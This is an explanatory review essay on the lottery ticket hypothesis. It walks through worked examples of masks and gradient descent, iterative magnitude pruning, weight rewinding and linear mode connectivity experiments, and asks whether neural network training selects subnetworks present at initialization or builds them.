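# Lottery tickets and supermasks: does training select subnetworks already present at initialization?

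## What would it mean for training to select rather than build?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. The result depends on the network's weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. The weights start out random, a state called the initialization, and training adjusts them step by step until the scores come out right. On the usual view, this adjustment builds the solution. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed instead that a random network already contains small parts that, trained alone, learn as well as the whole. Later researchers found parts that do far better than chance without any adjustment to their weights. If they are right, training may select more and build less than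 it seems to.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's neurons sit in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight on that connection and adds up the products. In every layer but the last, the sum then goes through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max{x, 0}, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

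A neuron in the last layer, where there is no ReLU, might have weights 0.5, -1.2 and 0.3. If its three inputs are all 1, it outputs 0.5 - 1.2 + 0.3 = -0.4. Suppose the right answer is 0.8. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and with squared error, a common choice, it is (-0.4 - 0.8)², or 1.44. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope is -2.4 for all three weights, so a step of one tenth of the slope adds 0.24 to each. The weights become 0.74, -0.96 and 0.54, the output becomes 0.32, and the loss falls to about 0.23. Repeated steps change all three weights without removing any, and bring them ever closer to 0.9, -0.8 and 0.7, which give exactly 0.8.

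In a real network the loss is an average over many examples, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates its slope from a small random batch of them at each step. The smallest network that Frankle and Carbin tested classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits using layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons. It has about 266,000 weights, which they adjusted 50,000 times on batches of 60 images.

Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Initialization picks a random starting point, and gradient descent moves downhill from there. A basin is a region whose solutions can be joined by straight lines along which the error does not rise, so averaging the weights of two solutions in it gives a network about as good as either. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity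 and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that standard image-recognition networks reach a point early in training after which they end up in the same basin even if the order of the training examples changes.

The digit network has over four times as many weights as its dataset has training images, and the largest network in Frankle and Carbin's experiments has 20 million weights. Researchers call such networks overparameterized because they have many more weights than the task seems to require. Pruning, the removal of weights after training, can eliminate over 90% of them without harming accuracy, and the usual method removes those closest to zero. But a network with only the remaining connections generally trains poorly from a new random initialization. The extra weights therefore seem to matter during training, even though the trained network doesn't need them.

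### Masks and subnetworks

A mask assigns each weight in a network a 1 if it is kept or a 0 if it is removed. The kept weights form a subnetwork. The share of weights kept is its density, and the share removed is its sparsity.

Applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to the neuron with its original random weights removes the weight of -1.2, so the output is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The neuron now gives the right answer, and neither of the remaining weights has changed. Removing a weight is the same as setting it to zero, so a mask does alter the network, but it cannot change the values of the weights it keeps.

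The masked neuron and the trained neuron give the same output for this input but different outputs for others. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, the masked neuron outputs 0.5 and the trained one 0.1. One example isn't enough to tell which is right, and a useful mask has to work for thousands of examples at once. But large networks have many possible masks. Three weights allow 2³ = 8 masks, while the 266,000 weights of the digit network allow a number of masks that is about 80,000 digits long.

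### Selection, a good start, or construction

The neurobiologist Gerald Edelman (1993) argued in *Neural Darwinism* that the brain adapts by selection from a repertoire of existing variants, not by instruction from the environment. The question about neural networks is similarly whether training selects subnetworks already present at initialization or builds them.

Selecting a network differs from building one only if the candidates are fixed before training. The candidates also can't include every possible setting of the weights, because every trained network is one of those settings and any learning would then count as selection. Here the candidates are a much smaller set, the subnetworks of one particular random network, with the weights they have at initialization.

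Under strict selection, learning only keeps or drops weights and never changes the ones it keeps. If the neuron above had to output 0.6, strict selection could get no closer than 0.5, the output of the best of its eight masks. A mask over untrained weights would be evidence for strict selection at scale if it matched the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on examples not used to choose the mask. To show that ordinary training works this way, an experimenter would also need to find that the important weights hardly move. Frankle and Carbin checked this for their winning tickets, the subnetworks that, trained alone from their original initial weights, match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. The tickets' weights moved further than the other weights. This is strong evidence that gradient descent did not work by strict selection in those networks, but it leaves open what a mask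 could achieve by itself.

A weaker possibility is that training selects a starting point. Some subnetworks begin better placed than others, and training then changes their weights. The neuron that has to output 0.6 could keep only the weight of 0.5 and raise it by 0.1. To test whether the initial values matter, an experimenter keeps the mask, replaces the original weights with new random ones, and trains again. If the subnetwork owed its success to a lucky start, it should now do worse, as Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets did. I think this control is necessary but not sufficient for showing that training selects a starting point.

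The mask comes from training the full network, so it may contain information that training produced, and the initial weights may do better only because that training started from them. Stronger evidence for selection would be a way to tell from the initial weights alone which subnetworks will do well.

In construction, training produces useful weight values that did not exist before. If the neuron had to output 5, no mask would get it above 0.8, so nearly the whole answer would have to come from changed weights. Experiments can test for construction by rewinding, which resets a subnetwork's weights to their values at an early step of the full network's training rather than at initialization. If the subnetwork trains well from the early step but badly from initialization, something it needs must have arisen between the two points. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), subnetworks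 that can reach full accuracy are known to exist after the full network has trained briefly, but are not known to exist in general at random initialization. However, a failure at initialization shows only that one search method found no good subnetwork, and one may still have existed.

Another test is to train two copies of a network from the same initialization, showing them the same examples in different orders, and check whether they end in the same loss basin. If they don't, the initialization alone did not determine the outcome. Training might still have selected from several promising subnetworks present at initialization, with the order of the examples affecting which one it selected. Such a result is therefore stronger evidence against a single predetermined subnetwork than against selection in general.

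Training may also combine selecting and building. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small ReLU networks to evaluate logical formulas, where they could read the pattern of signs that each neuron used to represent each clause. Some neurons began close to a useful pattern by chance. Training completed some of these near misses and rejected others, mostly at neurons that already carried several patterns. In one representative run, applying a mask from the trained network to the initial weights gave an accuracy of 0.856. Training the remaining 25% of weights raised this to 0.963, compared with 0.978 for the full trained network. Rejecting candidates is selection, but the gain from 0.856 to 0.963 came from changing weights. The 0.856 also depends partly on training, which produced the mask. Bebchuk and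 Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute Boolean formulas.

### Existing, being findable and being found

Discussions of lottery tickets often conflate three claims: that a good subnetwork exists in the random network, that some procedure can find it, and that ordinary training does find it. In the single-neuron example, the first two claims are true and the third is false. The mask (1, 0, 1) existed from the beginning, and trying all eight masks would have found it, but gradient descent instead reached the weights 0.9, -0.8 and 0.7.

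Whether a suitable subnetwork exists at initialization depends only on the random network. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any target network whose weights stay within certain bounds, a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates the target with no training. Researchers call such a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as even more striking than a winning ticket, which still has to be trained. The random network in the theorem is much larger than its target, so the theorem does not settle whether a network of ordinary size contains a subnetwork that can match the trained version of that same network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and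 van der Schaar, 2025) nevertheless takes the experiments and the theory together as strong evidence that winning tickets exist broadly, a more generous reading than the one in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*.

Malach and colleagues proved that a wide enough random three-layer network contains a subnetwork close to any given two-layer network, but they also showed that no efficient method can always find the best subnetwork, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Such a method would also solve the problem of computing the best two-layer ReLU network for arbitrary data, which is hard under those assumptions. This is a worst-case result, and it applies equally to training the weights of a two-layer network, which gradient descent often does well enough in practice. Efficient methods may therefore still find good subnetworks for the data people care about.

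Current methods for finding tickets require a lot of computation. Frankle and Carbin's procedure trains the network 15 or more times, and it identifies a ticket only after the full network has learned the task. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, concluded that researchers could not have found the existing tickets without that prior training, and Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider it impractical to identify tickets before training. *Double-Scoring* (2026) aims to make the search easier by changing the random network. An evolutionary procedure adjusts the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, so that good subnetworks are plentiful and a search algorithm can find them quickly. Such a subnetwork exists before any weight training, but part of building it now happens in the design of the initialization.

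The claim about ordinary training bears most directly on how networks learn. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD on the full network mainly trains a subset of well-initialized weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. They described the conjecture as untested, but others have since come close to treating it as the natural reading of the experiments. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), for instance, states that the existence of winning tickets suggests that practical training "resembles identification of a pre-existing subnetwork", although it presents this as an empirical regularity in the cases studied, not a theorem.

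It is unclear whether winning tickets support even that much. Experimenters find them by pruning a network that gradient descent has trained as a whole, so their existence is compatible with gradient descent having used every weight, as it did in the neuron with three weights. To support the conjecture, one would have to follow the full network during training and show that the subnetworks that started well improve more than comparable ones, and that the finished network depends mainly on them.

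## What did the first lottery ticket experiments show?

The lottery ticket experiments began with a puzzle about pruning. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) cut AlexNet, an image-recognition network, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. They trained each network, pruned it, and then continued training the remaining weights. They advised against giving the remaining connections new random weights because, they argued, gradient descent finds a good solution when the network is first trained but not when some layers are reinitialized and retrained.

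Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, compared continuing to train a pruned network with training the same smaller network from scratch. They removed whole filters, the small groups of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image to detect one pattern each, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. After losing 14% of its weights, the 56-layer network ResNet-56 had an error rate of 6.94% with continued training and 8.69% when trained from scratch. For VGG-16 the difference was smaller, 6.60% against 6.88%. They suggested that small networks may be harder to train.

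Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, described the puzzle to MIT News in 2019: if the network never had to be so big, why not build one of the right size at the beginning? But *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) had reported that pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 almost always did better when trained from scratch than when they kept their trained weights, so the difficulty of training pruned networks from scratch was less general than it had seemed.

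### The hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin proposed that small networks usually fail to train because they start from unsuitable random weights. The first version of their paper illustrated this with small networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) are enough to compute XOR, but only 17.6% of two-neuron networks reached zero loss from a random start, compared with 92.9% of ten-neuron networks. They then pruned trained ten-neuron networks down to two neurons and reset those neurons to their original weights. Of the networks that had reached zero loss at full size, 84.9% did so again when retrained.

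The lottery comparison fits this toy case well. Ten neurons contain 45 pairs, and each pair starts from the same random distribution as a separate two-neuron network, so on average about eight of the pairs should be able to learn XOR alone. Such pairs exist before training, and pruning found one far more often than a random choice would have. The experiment did not test whether the ten-neuron network relied on such a pair.

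The general hypothesis concerns a network f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights, with random initial values θ₀. Suppose that training from θ₀ reaches its lowest validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training, at step j, and that the network's test accuracy at that point is a. A mask m turns the initial network into the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its 0 or 1 in the mask. Training this subnetwork alone reaches the lowest validation loss at step j′, with accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, some mask exists for which

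j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|.

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the full network. A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many weights a winning ticket may keep. Later researchers often loosen the accuracy condition. In *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), for example, a winning ticket only has to come within a chosen margin of the full network's accuracy.

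### Iterative magnitude pruning

To look for such masks, Frankle and Carbin changed one step in the method of Han and colleagues. After pruning, they returned the remaining weights to their initial values instead of keeping the trained ones. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), works as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and start with a mask made up entirely of ones.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
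3. In each layer, find the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero and change their mask entries to 0.
4. Return every remaining weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as sparse as desired.

Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave a share of 0.8ⁿ. Three rounds leave about 51%, seven about 21% and fifteen about 3.5%. The digit network, Lenet-300-100, keeps slightly more because Frankle and Carbin pruned its output layer by only 10% per round. That layer has 1,000 weights, and removing too many can disconnect some outputs from the network. Seven rounds leave 21.1% of the network, or about 56,000 of its 266,000 weights, and fifteen leave 3.6%, or about 9,500.

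Pruning gradually worked better than pruning all at once. In the first version of the experiments, networks pruned in a single round began to lose accuracy at a density of 15%, while IMP matched the full network's accuracy down to a density of 2.8%. Removing 40% or more of the weights per round also gave worse results than removing 10% or 20%. Resetting the weights to their initial values θ₀ after every round worked better than continuing from the trained values and resetting once at the end.

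Each round is a full training run that determines which weights are present in the next, so the mask at 3.6% density depends on fifteen training runs. *One Loop, Two Gains* still describes iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) as the primary way to find winning tickets, with the same typical pruning rate of 20% per round.

### Results on digits and photographs

Frankle and Carbin first applied IMP to Lenet on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They measured learning speed by early stopping, the step at which validation loss is lowest, before the network starts to overfit its training images. Moderate pruning made the network learn faster. The fastest subnetwork kept 21.1% of the weights and reached early stopping 38% sooner than the full network. Further pruning slowed learning again, and subnetworks with 3.6% of the weights learned about as fast as the full network.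 These figures are averages over five networks with different initial weights, so they don't depend on a single lucky initialization.

If having more tickets improves the chance of a good one, larger networks should contain better tickets, though the evidence is mixed. When Frankle and Carbin varied the size of Lenet's hidden layers, tickets from larger networks were more accurate than tickets with the same number of weights from smaller networks. But they learned only marginally faster, and whatever the original size, the tickets' accuracy fell back to that of the full network once pruning left between roughly 9,000 and 15,000 weights. The accuracy advantage could also arise because larger networks keep more neurons after pruning, so their subnetworks can take forms that a smaller network cannot contain.

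The next tests trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 have two, four and six convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 neurons and an output layer. In each round, Frankle and Carbin removed 10% or 15% of the convolutional weights and 20% of those in the two 256-neuron layers. The winning tickets reached early stopping up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks, and their test accuracy was about 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher.

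The full networks classified all their training images correctly by the end of training, so the tickets' gain came from handling new images better. Pruning also worked well with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. With dropout, Conv-6 tickets reached 84.8% accuracy on validation images, compared with 81.3% for the full network.

### The same mask with new weights

Frankle and Carbin tested how much a ticket's success depends on its initial weights by keeping the mask and drawing new weights from the same random distribution. At 21% density, the Lenet subnetwork learned 2.51 times more slowly with new weights than with its original ones. In the first version of the experiment, the networks with new weights fell more than 0.15 points below the full network's accuracy at a density of about 31%, while the tickets did not fall that far until 1.5%. They concluded that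 a ticket's structure alone does not explain its success.

Good starting values for a given mask can turn up by chance, however. In the single-round version of the experiment, networks pruned to 35% of their weights and given new starting values took on average 27% longer to train than the full network, but the fastest of them trained faster than the average full network.

Structure also seems to help in some cases. At moderate pruning, Conv-2 and Conv-4 subnetworks with new weights kept or improved their accuracy at early stopping. The gain may come from having fewer weights rather than from the particular mask. Frankle and Carbin found that convolutional subnetworks with random masks ended up about as accurate as those with winning-ticket masks and new weights, although this comparison used accuracy at the end of training rather than at early stopping.

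On Lenet, the winning tickets' masks with new weights did beat random masks. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so connections to the outer pixels are of little use, and Han and colleagues had already found that pruning this network removes most of them. The mask thus reflects something the network learned about the data in training, and a subnetwork with new weights still benefits from it.

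Later tests of the control gave broadly similar results. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, retrained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10% of its weights and got 83.7% accuracy when they started from their original values and 80.9% when they started from new ones. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extended the test to networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The original tickets always did best, but the versions with new weights came close in two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11. In those two networks, keeping the right share of weights in each layer seemed to account for much of the tickets' success.

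### Selection of a starting point, or a mask that fits one start?

These results best support the idea that training selects a good starting point. The same connections learned much better from one set of random initial values than from others, so something about those values mattered. The results don't support the stricter idea that training selects a subnetwork that already performs well at initialization, because every ticket went through full training before it matched the original network.

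But training may still construct the subnetwork rather than select it, because the mask comes from a trained network. IMP keeps the weights that are large after training, and a weight's final size depends on both its initial value and how training changed it. The mask is therefore matched to the original initial values, and new ones would lack that match even if the originals had nothing special about them before training.

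Frankle and Carbin found that the size of the initial weights was not enough to identify a winning ticket. In most layers, the weights that survived pruning had tended to start further from zero, so the two researchers tried pruning the smallest initial weights before any training. The resulting subnetworks did even worse than winning tickets given new random weights. Drawing new weights from the distribution of the survivors' initial values helped very little.

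The starting values did not have to be exact either. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the initial weights barely changed a ticket's accuracy. Even with noise three times as large as the spread, tickets still beat those given entirely new weights. This suggests that a ticket does not depend on a precise coincidence among its weights.

Ticket weights move further in training than other weights, but this is also less informative than it looks, because IMP removes weights that end near zero and so favors those that moved away from zero. Frankle and Carbin raised this possibility and another, that winning tickets are a natural part of how networks learn.

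### Learning rates and small networks

The first experiments were small. Frankle recalled in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"* that he ran the first ones on his laptop and made up several of the networks because he did not yet know the standard ones. Reviewers at the NeurIPS conference, which rejected the paper in 2018, worried that he had hand-picked favorable training settings. He responded with thirty pages of tests at other settings, for which the team trained variants of Lenet more than 3,000 times. The revised paper won a best paper award at the ICLR conference in 2019. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, by 2023 Frankle no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he still saw lessons in the paper for how to do science.

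The results depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Frankle and Carbin found tickets in Lenet at every rate they tried, and in the convolutional networks at nearly all rates but not the highest. For two deeper networks, VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet, IMP found tickets at a rate of 0.01 but not at the usual 0.1, where the original initial weights did no better than new ones. Raising the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps let IMP find tickets at 0.1 for VGG-19, but only up to 0.03 for the ResNet.

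A low learning rate also makes the full network less accurate, and so easier for the ticket to match. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, repeated the ResNet experiment with a rate of 0.005 and the original short training schedule. The full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with new weights 80.3%. With a rate of 0.1 and about twice as much training, the full network reached 92.3%, and the ticket had no clear advantage over new weights. Some of the early tickets had therefore matched networks that were far below their best accuracy. For deeper networks, IMP finds tickets only if it rewinds the weights to a step slightly after initialization, according to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025).

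## Do winning tickets exist at initialization in larger networks?

By early 2019, two groups had repeated Frankle and Carbin's experiment with larger networks and standard training settings, and neither found that the original initial weights gave an advantage.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* traced the disagreement to the learning rate, which had also determined whether Frankle and Carbin found tickets in their deeper networks. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 pruned to 20% of its weights was trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from either its original initial weights or new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 90.9% accuracy and the new ones 89.7%. At the usual rate of 0.1, they gave 91.8% and 91.7%. When pruning removed whole filters instead of single weights, the original weights gave no advantage at either rate.

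In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested harder tasks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on English-to-German translation. They pruned each network gradually during a single training run, saved the final mask, reset the kept weights to their initial values and trained again. The retrained networks did not perform as well as the ones pruned during training at any sparsity they tried, from 50% to 98%.

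When Gale and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for longer and removed 80% of its weights along the way, it reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the full network. So a good sparse solution existed, but training the sparse network from the start did not reach it. They thought this was probably because the tasks were difficult and the models were large. Their procedure also differed from IMP, which retrains the remaining weights from their initial values in every round, so their masks may have suited the initial weights less well. But IMP soon failed on ResNet-50 too.

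### Rewinding

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argued that researchers had been pruning at the wrong moment. They trained the full network for a small number of steps k and saved its weights, Wₖ. They then ran IMP as before, but after each round of pruning they reset the remaining weights to their values in Wₖ instead of their initial values in W₀. This is called rewinding, and with k = 0 it is the same as the original procedure.

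They revised the hypothesis to fit these results. Suppose the full network reaches accuracy a* after T* steps, and let Wₖ be its weights after step k. Under the revised hypothesis, there is a k much smaller than T*, and a mask m that keeps a small share of the weights, such that the subnetwork m ⊙ Wₖ reaches at least a* in at most T* − k further steps. The original hypothesis is the special case k = 0.

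Rewinding the weights to their values early in training, instead of to initialization, also worked on ImageNet. ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with 30% of its weights when rewound to epoch 4 of 90, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Inception-v3 did so with 30% of its weights when rewound to epoch 6 of 171, and the smaller SqueezeNet with half of its weights when rewound to epoch 10 of 150. With repeated rounds of pruning and rewinding to epoch 6, ResNet-50 needed only 20% of its weights. Networks with the same masks lost accuracy at every level of pruning if their weights were reset to initialization or to new random values.

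In the fuller paper that replaced this one, Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks winning tickets, because a winning ticket succeeds through lucky random weights, and at k > 0 the weights are no longer random. They call any subnetwork that reaches full accuracy a matching subnetwork, whichever step its training starts from.

The new name reflects a difference that matters for the question of selection. At k = 0, the candidates are the subnetworks of one random network, which all exist before training starts. At k = 500, the candidates are the subnetworks of W₅₀₀, in which each weight is its initial value plus 500 updates. Those updates depend on the training images and on all the other weights in the network, including the ones that the mask will later remove, so different images would have produced different candidates. Training may still select one of these candidates,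 but its first 500 updates helped create them.

The original claim was also that the subnetwork could have trained alone. A subnetwork from step 500 has not trained alone, because it spent those 500 steps as part of the full network, where the weights that were later removed influenced the values of the ones that remain.

### Measuring when the outcome is settled

To explain why a few hundred steps make such a difference, Frankle and colleagues developed a test they call instability analysis. It measures how much the result of training depends on SGD noise, the randomness that comes from the order of the examples and from the random crops and flips applied to images. The test has four steps:

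1. Train the network from its random initialization for k steps and save the weights Wₖ.
2. Make two copies of Wₖ and train both to the end with different SGD noise, which gives two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂.
3. Measure the error of the networks on the straight line between them. Each point on this line has the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for some α between 0 and 1. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values.
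4. Take the highest error on the line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

If E(W) is the error of a network with weights W, then

instability = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

If the two copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst network on the straight line between them has an error of 10%, the instability is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues count anything below 2% as stable, to allow for measurement noise. They average each result over three initializations, with three pairs of runs per initialization. When the instability is near zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected, meaning they lie in the same basin.

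A network halfway between two good ones can be bad. Suppose that in one copy, one neuron responds to vertical edges and its neighbor to horizontal ones, while in the other copy the roles are reversed. Both copies work, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both kinds of edge, and the layers after them no longer receive the signals they depend on.

At initialization, only the small digit network was stable. For every other network that Frankle and colleagues tested, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, so the same initial weights led to different basins depending on the noise. These networks all became stable well before the end of training. The table shows when each network became stable, measured on test images, and when the sparse subnetworks found by IMP became stable.

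| Network (images) | Weights kept by IMP | Accuracy lost at k = 0 | Subnetwork stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 16.8% | 3.2 points | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | 2.8 points | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 30% | 2.4 points | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 30% | 2.4 points | epoch 6 (3.5%) | epoch 28 (16%) |

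Copies made later also have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which could by itself make them look more stable. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full number of steps regardless of k, the step at which they were made. The instability was indistinguishable from before. Measuring on training images instead of test images made more difference. The full ResNet-50 then became stable only after epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they examined.

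The stability of the sparse subnetworks explained why IMP had succeeded in some settings and failed in others. At k = 0, the ResNet-50 subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a randomly pruned network of the same size and 73.4% for the IMP mask with new random weights. All three were well below the full network and close to one another, so neither the mask nor the original initial weights helped much on ImageNet. The IMP subnetworks that matched the full network from initialization were those of the digit network, and of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a low or gradually increased learning rate. These were also the only IMP subnetworks that were stable at initialization. The learning rate changes that made IMP work in Frankle and Carbin's experiments therefore also made training less sensitive to noise.

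Rewinding had the same effect without any change to the learning rate. As k increased, the subnetworks of the four networks in the table became stable, and they matched the accuracy of the full networks at almost the same point. Their training error also fell, so the gain was not only in accuracy on new images. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training error reached zero, which the unstable subnetworks never achieved.

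This is a correlation, and stability alone is not enough, because a network can reach the same basin every time and still find a poor solution there. Randomly pruned versions of the digit network were nearly stable at initialization but reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the full network.

### Three ranges of sparsity

The results also depend on how much of the network remains after pruning. Frankle and colleagues ran IMP on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many densities and rewinding points, and counted a subnetwork as matching if its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's. The results fell into three ranges of density.

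When enough weights remain, even a randomly chosen subnetwork matches the full network. The threshold is a density of 80% for ResNet-20 and 16.8% for VGG-16, which has more than fifty times as many weights. At intermediate densities, down to 13.4% for ResNet-20 and 1.2% for VGG-16, only subnetworks found by IMP match, and only when rewound to a suitable point. At lower densities, neither kind matches from any rewinding point tested.

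An experiment at high density can't show whether the starting weights matter, because almost any subnetwork will train well. Several of the tests in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* kept 20% or more of the weights of VGG-16, where random subnetworks also succeed. In their first rewinding paper, Frankle and colleagues had found that a VGG-19 trained with a gradually increasing learning rate could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match the full network when the remaining weights started from new random values. When they started from their original values, it could lose up to 99%.

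In the intermediate range, subnetworks that kept between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights of ResNet-20, or between 6.9% and 1.5% of those of VGG-16, became stable and matching at about the same step. At higher densities within this range, the two steps differed. At densities too low for any subnetwork to match, accuracy still improved when the subnetwork became stable.

### Transformers and pretrained models

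Most of this evidence comes from image classification, and rewinding does not matter equally for every kind of network. *Playing Lottery Tickets in Style Transfer Models* (2022) tested two networks that redraw one picture in the style of another. The smallest matching subnetworks had a sparsity of 89.2% in one network and 73.7% in the other, with no notable difference between rewinding points from 0% to 40% of the way through training.

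Yu and others found Transformer subnetworks that came close to the performance of the full models, according to a 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* lists that work among the cases in which matching subnetworks appear after the full network has trained briefly, so it is evidence for the revised hypothesis and not for tickets at initialization. In models that combine images and text, Gan and others found exact matches hard to obtain, but subnetworks with 50% to 70% of the weights removed kept 99% of the full model's accuracy.

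Experiments on pretrained language models don't show whether winning tickets exist at initialization, because their masks select from weights that have already been trained. Chen and others found trainable subnetworks in BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and Maene and colleagues describe these as winning tickets that needed no rewinding. But Chen and others reset the subnetworks to BERT's pretrained weights, which came from long training on text, so in the terms used here they rewound to a very late k. Prasanna and others pruned BERT after further training on specific tasks and found that even the worst subnetworks could still learn well, so most of the pretrained weights were useful.

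The evidence for tickets at initialization is therefore weakest in the large networks people most want to understand. The survey lists scalability as an open problem. One reason is the amount of computation IMP requires, which is also why most of the ImageNet results above come from pruning once instead of in rounds.

### What the first steps need

The rewinding point comes so early that the network has learned little from most of its data. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Mansheej Paul and colleagues tested which parts of the data the steps before that point depend on. They used ResNets with 20, 32 and 56 layers on three sets of small photographs. For each set, they found a step t* from which IMP produced subnetworks that matched the full network, which was step 400 for CIFAR-10 and step 800 for CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. They then changed the data used before the rewinding point, leaving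 the later data the same, and usually halved the number of steps before that point.

A small random sample of the images could replace the full dataset for the same number of steps. For CIFAR-100, 4.1% of the images did as well as all of them, and for CINIC-10, 28.4% did. The network processes more images in this phase than these samples contained, so it went through them more than once. Repeated passes through a few images were at least as useful here as a larger variety.

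Easy images worked even better than random ones. Paul and colleagues measured difficulty by how far a network's predictions were from the correct answer early in training, averaged over ten networks. Training on the easiest images for t*/2 steps gave as good a starting point as training on all images for t* steps. The hardest images gave a worse starting point than random ones, and on CIFAR-10 they were hardly better than no early training, even though hard images matter for a full network's final accuracy.

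The saving in steps partly depends on not counting the training used to rank the images. To rank the CIFAR-10 images, the researchers trained each of the ten networks for 7,800 steps, so the choice of easy images relied on much more training than it saved.

Correct labels also mattered. When Paul and colleagues gave random labels to half of the images during the early phase, the resulting starting point was no better than a random initialization. Training on the easiest images avoided this problem, because mislabeled images count as hard and are left out. However, *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* cites an earlier experiment in which a much longer training phase without human labels could replace the usual one.

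These results show that an arbitrary small change to the random weights is not enough. The network has to learn something true about the images in its first steps, though a few simple regularities seem to suffice.

### Reducing the noise instead

If IMP fails because training is too noisy, less noisy training should make it work from initialization. Maene and colleagues tested this by increasing the batch size. Larger batches give SGD more precise gradient estimates, and if one batch contained the whole dataset, the order of the examples would make no difference.

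In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds of iterative magnitude pruning and returned the weights to their initial values after every round. With the usual batch size of 128, the subnetworks did no better than the same masks with new random weights. Batches of 512 gave mixed results, which improved when the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten epochs. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, the subnetworks did clearly better with their original initial weights than with new ones, and instability was low in the same settings.

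Maene and colleagues concluded that IMP's success depends on the training procedure and not on the network. They proposed that tickets exist in all networks and that a failure to find them shows only that IMP was unstable. Frankle and colleagues had already conceded that equally good subnetworks might exist at initialization without IMP being able to find them, so the two groups disagree mainly about how likely it is that such subnetworks exist.

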